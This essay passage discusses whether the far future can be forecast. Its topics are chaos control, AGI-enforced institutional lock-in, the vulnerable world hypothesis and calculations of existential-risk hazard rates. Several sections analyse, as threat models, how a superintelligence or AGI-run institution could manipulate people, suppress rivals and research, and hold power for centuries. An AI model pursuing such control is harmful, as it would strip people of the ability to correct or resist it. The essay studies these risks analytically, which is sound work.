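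Such a result would show that the evidence available in 1911 was enough for a better thinker to derive the theory four years early. It would strengthen the case that a superintelligence could anticipate human science by doing it first. It wouldn't count against Popper, because the model wouldn't have the theory until it derived it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* adds that if AI could rediscover old theories, or find simple laws in artificial worlds, but produced no comparable advances in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

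Nuclear fission would be much harder to predict for a model whose training data ended in 1911. Physicists had only just learned that atoms have a nucleus, and nobody had yet discovered the neutron, the particle that triggers fission.

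## Making the future predictable by controlling it

Nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature in Paris on a particular afternoon next January, but a heated flat there will probably be at about 20°C because its thermostat keeps it there. Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay made similar points in reply. One pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can still act on it. A superintelligence might likewise not need to foresee the next thousand years if it could correct events whenever they strayed from its plan.

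### What a thermostat needs

A simple thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns the heating on below 19.5°C and turns it off above 20.5°C. It works without a weather forecast. Suppose an open window cools the room by 1°C an hour. If the thermostat checks every minute, the temperature falls by less than 0.02°C between checks. If it checked once a day, the room could be freezing before the heating came on.

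The heater also has to be powerful enough, and it has to change the temperature in the right direction. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't cool a room during a heatwave.

A room's temperature is easy to control because a small error doesn't grow by itself. Controlling a chaotic system requires correcting small errors before they grow too large to cancel.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

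*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed adjustments can turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, but they are all unstable, so the system drifts away from any path it comes near. The method is to choose one of these paths, wait until the system approaches it, and then keep nudging the system back.

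The equation that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) shows how this works. If *x* is exactly 0.75 it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But any small error *e* doubles and changes sign at each step, so 0.751 becomes 0.748 and then 0.754. Now suppose a controller can change the 4 by a small amount δ for one step. The next error is then roughly

new error = −2e + 0.1875δ

Setting δ to 10.7 times *e* cancels the error. When *x* is 0.751, the controller raises the 4 to 4.0107 for one step, and *x* returns to 0.7500. The correction doesn't have to be exact, since the error still shrinks if δ is anywhere between about 5.4 and 16 times *e*. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* points out that without noise the corrections shrink to nothing.

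If the controller can't change the 4 by more than 0.0107, it has to wait until *x* comes within 0.001 of 0.75, which takes about 700 steps on average. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait. Because a tiny push soon grows into a large change, a controller that knows how the system responds can choose a push that quickly sends the system towards the target.

The method doesn't need the system's equations, because the controller can estimate the necessary numbers from recordings. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successful experiments on systems including a magnetic ribbon, a laser, an electronic circuit and a chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit near a point that follows the Moon around the Earth.

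Chaos can even make control easier. Small adjustments to a system with one stable cycle only alter that cycle slightly, whereas a chaotic system has many different cycles for the controller to choose from. But small adjustments can only steer the system onto paths it already contains.

Noise and delay are the main dangers. Suppose random jolts move *x* by up to a millionth at every step. A controller that corrects every step keeps the error at about that size. If it stops correcting for ten steps, the error can reach a thousandth, which is the most its small corrections can handle. An unusually large jolt can also throw the system off the path, and the controller must then wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues noted such failures, and *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* studies how they happen when the noise is weak.

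If each measurement arrives one step late, no fixed ratio of δ to *e* will hold *x* at 0.75, because the error has already doubled by then. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* investigates better methods for such cases. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead to control systems that move too fast for the original method.

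Control still depends on prediction, but only as far ahead as a correction takes to work. An agent that wanted to keep a system on course for a thousand years would need many accurate short-term forecasts rather than a single accurate forecast of the whole period.

Efforts to control the weather show how hard even that is. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann helped propose a project to forecast the weather by computer and then control it. The Transmitter describes how the forecasting succeeded but the control mostly failed. In 1947 an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The hurricane then turned and hit Georgia, though it may have been turning anyway. The team had no model good enough to predict what the dry ice would do, and no way to correct the storm's course afterwards.

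### Steering one person

AI Impacts argues that nobody, however intelligent, could completely control a human brain. A controller has to act faster than the Lyapunov time, and its signals have to cancel the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies. If random molecular motion in the brain grows until it affects behaviour, the controller would need to make microscopic corrections inside the brain more than once a second, which it couldn't do with speech or pictures.

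If the noise averages out before it affects behaviour, most of the important disturbances would come from what the person sees and hears, and someone else could control many of them.

A manipulator rarely needs complete control. An employer can be fairly sure that an employee will be at a desk at nine o'clock without knowing what the employee will think about on the way. If a train is cancelled, the employee takes a bus. People keep adjusting what they do to reach their goals, so someone who can influence a person's goals doesn't have to control each adjustment. AI Impacts' conclusion is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, even if it is right about molecules.

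An AI's influence over a person may still wear off. One reader of Heninger and Johnson suggested that if an AI had to keep renewing its influence, a retreat in nature might be enough to free someone from it. The AI could prevent that by staying in contact, but to control a society for a thousand years it would have to do so with some forty generations.

### Steering a society

Central banks already try to steer whole economies. The Bank of England aims to keep inflation at 2% by changing interest rates, but each change takes about two years to have its full effect. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after the pandemic and a jump in energy prices. The bank couldn't act fast enough to stop the rise, but it helped bring inflation back to 2% by May 2024, partly because energy prices fell.

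A controller can also change a system's rules instead of nudging its state. If it permanently changes the 4 in the equation to 3.83, the chaos disappears without any well-timed corrections. One neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter thinks drugs or stimulation may work similarly in the brain, limiting the range of activity without controlling it in detail. Laws and taxes change the rules of a society. Using them requires much less information than constant nudging, but people notice them and can resist.

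Controlling a society differs from controlling a laser mainly because people can resist. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader noted that even much less intelligent people can undo a powerful outsider's small interventions if they monitor the situation more closely than it does. An agent that wanted reliable control for centuries would therefore have to keep its opponents too weak to interfere, or make sure everyone powerful shared its goals.

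### The case for institutions that don't change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI would make this possible. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper assumes an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It doesn't need to be a superintelligence.

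Lock-in is a state in which a society's main institutions or values cannot be changed from within for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if people had real doubt about it before then and far fewer outcomes are plausible afterwards. By that definition, lock-in makes the future easier to forecast.

"Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" claims that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if it began with uncontested military and economic power. It could store its goals digitally, check its AIs against one another and operate without needing people to take over from earlier generations. The paper argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

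Storing the goals is the easiest part. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and a system keeps three copies. Once a year it compares them and restores any bit that disagrees with the other two. It loses a bit only if two of its copies flip in the same year, which has a chance of

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

Over a thousand years, that adds up to a chance of three in a billion. If nobody checked the copies until the end, the chance would be about three in a million. Frequent correction matters here for the same reason it does in a chaotic system. With nine copies, a mind that took up 10¹⁵ bits would have about a one in eight billion chance of losing even one bit in a thousand years.

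This works only if the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy all nine copies if they were in one building, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest spreading them across the world. Distance wouldn't help if someone sent every site the same faulty or malicious update. Finnveden and colleagues consider the case for preserving information solid, but they name cybersecurity as a main uncertainty in their argument about how much control the institution would need over everyone else.

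### Keeping the meaning as well as the text

Even a perfectly stored goal has to be applied to new situations. An AI that enforced a constitution for centuries would have to keep learning, and its goals might shift as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the AI's original version to judge difficult cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

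Before a simulated Madison could rule on the rights of AIs, someone would have to explain to him what an AI is, and the explanation might determine his ruling. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose giving different explanations to many copies of him and having the copies compare their conclusions. That would reduce the influence of any one explanation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every copy made, just as averaging AI forecasts doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

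Finnveden and colleagues' argument also depends on AIs that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to build. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use AIs no more capable than people and test them for as long as it liked. That seems plausible, but it assumes that the institution gets reliable AIs before less reliable ones take over. They are less sure about this part of the argument than about storage. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every way that goals might drift.

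If all else failed, they say, an institution could forbid any inquiry that might change its values, or stop technological progress altogether.

### Rulers who never die and rivals who never win

Governments have often changed because their rulers died. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI could remove the need for succession by running the state itself or by keeping rulers alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies.

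Removing death might matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer, because most lose power in other ways. Copies of a dictator could also turn against each other, because each might want power for itself. A ruler who lives for a thousand years may also change their mind. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that immortal people might learn more from their mistakes than mortals do.

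Loyal machines would protect a ruler from many of the other threats. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that automated armies and bureaucracies would end that dependence. AI surveillance could then stop anyone from building a rival force.

Foreign rivals are harder to remove. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that their institution has no such rivals, which may be the least secure of their conditions. MacAskill thinks AI could leave one institution without rivals by speeding up growth so much that a small lead soon became decisive. But rivals who expected that would have strong reasons to copy, sabotage or attack the leader before then.

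MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how lock-in could happen without a single winner. Two countries could build their armed forces to obey a treaty, which might then bind them even if both came to regret it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that no border ever moved again. MacAskill admits that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

Distance could also weaken control. In the discussion of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post about MacAskill's essay, a reader objected that settlements around different stars couldn't stay in close enough contact to remain alike. Even for the nearest star, a question and its answer would take more than eight years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry an exact copy of the goals. That works only if the goals don't drift while the settlements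 are on their own.

### A record no one has

MacAskill argues that a regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the one before, seven of them would add up to 1,270 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be about 48%.

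That calculation assumes that each period is twice as long as the last but just as safe, so the yearly risk has to halve from one period to the next. An institution with a constant 1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500.

An institution would have to last for a very long time before its record could show that it was so safe. Fifty years without failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about 6%. Engineers could test AIs in simulations and examine their internal workings, but those tests would cover only the problems someone had thought to include. For centuries, anyone who believed the institution was permanent would be relying mainly on argument.

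Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own case that this could be the most important century in history (Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*). He called his earlier treatment of it hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large systems decay as they age, and that a world government would have no competitors to replace it when it decayed. One of his examples is old software, which gets harder and harder to change. Whether AGI could keep repairing its own institutions indefinitely is an open question.

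MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that narrowing the range of possible futures needn't make the future better or worse on average. That is a fair point about value, but a narrower range would still help a forecaster.

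### A forecast that someone enforces

If an institution had a 95% chance of keeping its constitution in force until the year 3000, a forecaster could assign that outcome a 95% probability. This would be far more informative than giving a million possible governments one chance in a million each. The forecast would be reliable because the institution was enforcing the constitution, whether or not anyone else had heard the forecast.

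Only what the institution enforced would become predictable in this way. A thermostat makes the temperature of a flat easy to forecast, but the heating bill still depends on the weather. Similarly, a forecaster might know that a constitution would survive without knowing what rebellions or shortages it would face, or what people would write, believe and invent within its limits.

Forecasters in 2026 also can't use this kind of certainty, because they don't know who would establish such an institution or what it would enforce. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will lock in one of 100 equally likely constitutions. Each constitution then has a 0.3% chance of being locked in, even if the one chosen will be almost permanent. The superintelligence that carried out the plan could forecast much better, because it would know its own intentions.

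### What a locked society can't prepare for

Popper argued that future discoveries make history unpredictable. An institution that wanted complete predictability would therefore have to restrict research, but it might need the results of that research to survive. In 1956 the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described the general problem, which is that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it may face. A thermostat connected only to a heater cannot cool a room in a heatwave, and an institution would similarly fail against a danger for which it had no working response.

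Finnveden and colleagues give a historical example, though for a different purpose. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Historians dispute how far the suppression went. Japan could buy modern weapons from abroad, but a world government that had stopped research everywhere would have nobody to buy from.

The institution could let its own AIs do research in secret and forbid everyone else from doing it. It would then be better prepared, but its future would depend on discoveries that even its AIs couldn't predict, and learning about them might change the AIs' goals. MacAskill answers that the problem would eventually end, because a civilisation that had discovered every important technology would face no more technological surprises. But a civilisation might believe too early that it had reached this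 point, as Michelson did about physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most future technologies might be ones nobody has imagined yet.

Lock-in can be an existential catastrophe if it makes bad values permanent. Even well-meaning rulers would probably lock in some mistakes, as nearly every past society would have done. MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend partly on new generations seeing things differently, and a government that designed its citizens to agree with it would lose that way of correcting its mistakes.

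A society could instead lock in a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons and protection for voting, and leave the rest open. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that some stability of this kind would be good. Locking in only a few rules would give up most of the predictability, since voters and scientists could still take the society in directions nobody had forecast. They could also notice a danger its founders had missed and respond to it.

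## Whether technological progress must create new existential risks

Continuing research may create new dangers, but stopping it may leave a society unable to handle a danger it meets later. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball more through luck than through wise policy.

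Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments might then have closed physics departments and tried to confiscate every battery, but people would probably still have destroyed many cities.

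### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

In that condition, which describes the world today, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

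Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever caused an existential catastrophe. He also names a stronger version about existential catastrophe, but uses the lower threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic policies.

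The hypothesis gives no date, so no number of safe inventions could refute it. Bostrom treats it as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### From easy bombs to hidden accidents

If nuclear bombs were easy to make, the danger would come from the number of people who could use them. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each could destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. If a single attack could kill billions, as with some imaginable biological weapons, a 99.999% chance of stopping each attacker would still leave an 8% chance of missing at least one.

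Other inventions could give ordinary leaders a reason to cause a disaster (Type-2a). During the Cold War, missile submarines made a surprise attack less tempting, because neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's submarines at once. If someone had invented an easy way to track them, either side might have attacked first for fear that the other would.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action that saved each of them less than 1% of their income, even if the combined effect devastated civilisation.

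A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk in something that even careful, cooperative people would decide to try. Scientists can miss large effects, as American physicists did in 1954 when they calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute.

These examples show several ways an invention could devastate civilisation, but most are altered versions of history. They aren't evidence that such an invention remains to be discovered.

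### Remedies with risks of their own

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, beginning with restricting technology. He thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of its potential. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more promising. A government could discourage cheaper ways to enrich uranium, for example, and pay for better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gives people more time to develop defences, but it doesn't solve the problem if no defence is possible.

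Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives so that half as many were willing to destroy civilisation might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 to 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one such person or thousands to cause devastation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of four tenfold ranges, from 1 to 10 up to 1,000 to 10,000, halving the number of willing people would prevent devastation in only about 7.5% of cases. Persuading a few powerful governments to be more peaceful could reduce Type-2a risk by much more.

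The remaining remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. It would deal with many Type-1 dangers, but it wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other. Stopping them would require a global institution that could overrule them.

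The remedy could lead to lock-in, because a tyrant could use the same system to prevent any rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers but doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

Waiting for a clear threat before building such institutions is also risky. Bostrom points out that the two superpowers failed to disarm in several decades of trying, even though both accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. With some inventions, the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack.

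### A finite Earth and cheaper destruction

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) had raised the general problem in the magazine article *Can We Survive Technology?* more than sixty years earlier. He argued that until the early twentieth century, industrial societies could expand over more of the Earth to absorb the tensions that technology caused. People mostly used faster machines and communications to operate on a larger scale, not to finish the same work sooner. The size of the planet limited this growth, and he thought humanity had nearly reached that limit. Weapons also worked so quickly that minor inventions could be decisive before anyone devised a defence.

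Von Neumann didn't think banning particular technologies would solve this. He wrote that technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. He expected people to rely on many small, sensible decisions instead of a general cure. That is a weak plan for an invention if people couldn't recover from a single mistake with it, but it describes fairly well how governments have managed nuclear weapons since.

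In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world better, they build more powerful tools, which increase the harm that one person or a small group can cause. Someone with typical education and resources may eventually be able to do catastrophic damage to all of humanity by following a cheap, simple recipe, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin".

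His model is a curve sketched without numbers, but an example shows how it might work. Suppose a method of destroying civilisation costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every five years. After 100 years, the cost would have halved 20 times, to about $9,500. At first only governments and the richest people could afford it, but by the end hundreds of millions of people could, even though no single step in that century would have looked like a black ball.

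Nielsen also describes evidence against his model. Over the past four centuries, individuals have become much more powerful, yet violence between people has gradually fallen. He credits better institutions and cooperation, which he calls a growing "supply" of safety. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what protection already exists. A pathogen that would kill most of one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and nuclear missiles would be less dangerous if a working shield had come first.

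He worries most about "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. He expects people to find recipes for ruin eventually if research continues under existing institutions, and he thinks a superintelligence would speed this up even if it obeyed its users perfectly. He admits that this rests largely on intuition, and that physicists and economists tend to have different intuitions about it.

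### What the urn's arithmetic depends on

Suppose every invention has the same independent chance *p* of being a black ball. After *n* inventions, the chance of having drawn at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each invention has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% after a thousand inventions and 99.995% after ten thousand. If the risks are independent and *p* stays fixed above zero, the chance of disaster approaches 100% as inventions accumulate, however small *p* is.

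A record without catastrophe doesn't rule out a dangerous invention in the future. If each invention carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance that a thousand in a row were safe. If every patent counts as an invention, the risk per invention must be far smaller, because the United States alone has granted more than ten million patents. Some philosophers also give a clean record less weight because, if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be left to observe it. This matters less for Bostrom's lower threshold, the death of 15% of the population, because most people would survive to record it.

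The long-run answer changes if the urn is finite. Suppose only 1,000 important inventions remain in it, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black. There is then a 37% chance that none is black. Once a civilisation has made them all, it faces no further danger from new inventions, though existing ones could still harm it.

The draws may also depend on one another because they share the same laws of physics. Suppose there is a 50% chance that physics allows no black balls, and a 50% chance that each invention has a 1 in 500 risk. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of disaster after a thousand inventions is 43%, compared with 63% if the draws were independent. After ten thousand it is about 50% instead of 99.995%, and it can never exceed 50%. Some inventions also come in groups, which Bostrom pictures as strings between the balls, so that pulling out one drags others with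 it.

Protective inventions can matter even more. Suppose each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black and a 2 in 1,000 chance of being a protection that makes every later black ball harmless. Whichever comes first then settles the outcome, and the chance that the black ball comes first is

1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

This remains true no matter how long people keep inventing. Real protections are rarely so complete, and von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are often too close together to separate. Still, in the urn model, disaster is inevitable only if the risks of future draws don't shrink fast enough.

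### Adding up the hazards

The same point is clearer when researchers count risk per century instead of per invention. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before it. If *h₁* is the hazard in the first century, *h₂* in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If it halved every century, to 1 in 12, then 1 in 24, the chance would be about 70%. If the halving continued for a million years, that figure would hardly fall, because nearly all of the risk comes in the first few centuries.

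Logarithms show what separates the two cases. They turn the product into a sum, and for a small hazard the logarithm of 1 − *h* is close to −*h*, so

survival ≈ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

If the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite total, and none reaches 100%, there is some chance of surviving indefinitely. If the total grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero.

A falling hazard isn't always enough to give humanity a lasting chance of survival. If the hazard is 1/6 in the first century, 1/12 in the second, 1/18 in the third and so on, it approaches zero, but its sum over the centuries grows without limit. The chance of survival is about 60% after ten centuries and 28% after a thousand centuries, and it eventually approaches zero.

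For the next thousand years, however, the size of the first ten terms matters more than the infinite sum. A constant 6.7% risk of catastrophe per century would make catastrophe certain in the long run but still leave an even chance of reaching 3026 without one.

The condition also shows why a fixed limit on risk can't protect people permanently. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at a level such as 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a hazard of 1% a month gives an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. If it lasted a century, the chance of survival would be about 6 in a million. The proposal is for a short period of rapid AI development, but any lasting policy would have to keep reducing the hazard.

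### Estimates of the hazard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. They based this on records of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Ord's total is more than a thousand times larger, mainly because he thinks AI and engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than any natural danger.

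In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 1% and the median expert 6%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% and 20%. Months of discussion changed their views very little, although the organisers had hoped it would bring the groups closer together.

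Here is what each estimate would mean for a thousand years if the hazard stayed constant:

| Estimate | Risk | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | below 1 in 870,000 per year | above 99.8% |
| Extinction, median superforecaster | 1% by 2100 | 88% |
| Extinction, median expert | 6% by 2100 | 45% |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 1 in 6 per century | 16% |

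Part of the gap comes from the definition, because Ord's figure includes permanent losses that people survive as well as extinction. None of these forecasts has a track record. The superforecasters had the better general record, but it covers forecasts over months, and they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more than the experts did. The constant-hazard column is only for comparing the estimates. Nobody in the tournament was asked to forecast the year 3000, and Ord doesn't expect the hazard he estimates to stay the same.

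### Growth that first raises risk and then lowers it

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) tries to explain why the hazard might eventually fall. It begins with a world whose hazard depends only on its level of technology. If people stopped all progress, the hazard would stay constant and catastrophe would eventually be certain. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous stage. For example, with a 1% annual hazard, the chance of surviving a 100-year stage is 37%, but shortening the stage to 50 years raises it to 61%.

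This doesn't show that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and let *x* be the fraction they choose to consume. Then

consumption = A × x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Technology makes the world more dangerous, but cutting *x* makes it safer. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Replacing *x* with consumption divided by *A* gives

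hazard = constant × consumption² / A

If technology (*A*) doubles and consumption stays the same, the hazard halves. People can also consume more each year and still become safer, as long as consumption grows more slowly than the square root of *A*.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people will increasingly choose safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. At first people accept the risks of new technology because they badly want its benefits, so the hazard rises. Later they spend enough on safety to bring it down. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. If the later fall is fast enough, the hazards add up to a finite total. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the general shift from growth towards safety as consistent with data.

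The model depends on the assumption that β is larger than α, which means that giving up consumption can always reduce risk faster than new technology raises it. One of Nielsen's dominant recipes would break that assumption, because no amount of spending would provide a defence. Aschenbrenner's earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* also includes a case in which catastrophe is unavoidable if risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and safety research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

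The model could fail because of rivalry between countries, even if good defences exist. One reader in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. This seems the most serious objection. The United States was among the richest countries in the world when it built most of its nuclear weapons, and each superpower could reasonably think that stopping alone would make it less safe.

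Faster growth can also increase the risk if safety policy doesn't keep up. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. The denominator represents protection that improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

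Some risks come from making a discovery rather than from living with it. Gan calls these step hazards, and distinguishes them from state hazards, whose risk adds up for as long as a situation lasts. Keeping nuclear weapons ready to fire is a state hazard. Training a new AI with unknown abilities is a step hazard, and doing it more slowly doesn't necessarily make it safer. A pause stops new step hazards but leaves state hazards in place. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind is larger and on how much safety research people do in the meantime. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

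In the newer abstract for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a reasonable case against stopping all technological development, but it doesn't show that speeding up any particular technology is safe.

### Whether the danger is temporary

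Ord thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that began with nuclear weapons, because people gained the power to destroy themselves before they gained the wisdom to avoid it. Others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, had called this the "time of perils". Ord hopes that people will eventually reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. He guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving its potential. With a 1 in 6 risk this century, that implies about a 60% chance of success if humanity gets through the century. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of getting through the next ten centuries alone would be about 16%.

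The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a fall. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he showed how much depends on it. If the risk is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

(1 − r) / r

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would survive only five more centuries on average. Preventing a catastrophe this century would save much less of the future than people usually suppose, because another would probably follow within a few hundred years. So anyone who believes that the risk is high now and that reducing it would protect an enormous future must also believe that the risk will later fall sharply.

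Thorstad considered several reasons why existential risk might fall. Settling other planets, for example, could protect humanity from an asteroid, but it would help less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there. He also criticised Aschenbrenner's original growth model for tying risk to consumption when the main worry is technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model makes risk depend directly on technology, and they believe it answers his criticism, but it doesn't provide evidence that governments will choose the safety policies it describes.

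Thorstad's doubts don't show that the hazard will stay high. Someone who accepts his conclusion could equally think that today's risk is lower than Ord believes.

### Problems that people can solve

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that people can become safe by halting progress. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that problems are inevitable because every solution creates new problems, but that any problem can be solved with the right knowledge unless the laws of physics forbid a solution.

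On this view, stopping progress is also fatal, because a society that stops learning will sooner or later face a plague, a change in climate or an asteroid that it doesn't know how to handle. Deutsch thinks the best preparation for unknown dangers is to create knowledge and wealth quickly, since nobody can prepare a specific defence against a danger they haven't imagined.

How long a stagnant society would survive depends on which technologies it keeps. If people could somehow lose all their dangerous technology and face only natural extinction risks, they would have a better than 99.8% chance of surviving the next thousand years. If technology stayed at its current level, they would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If these posed a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37%.

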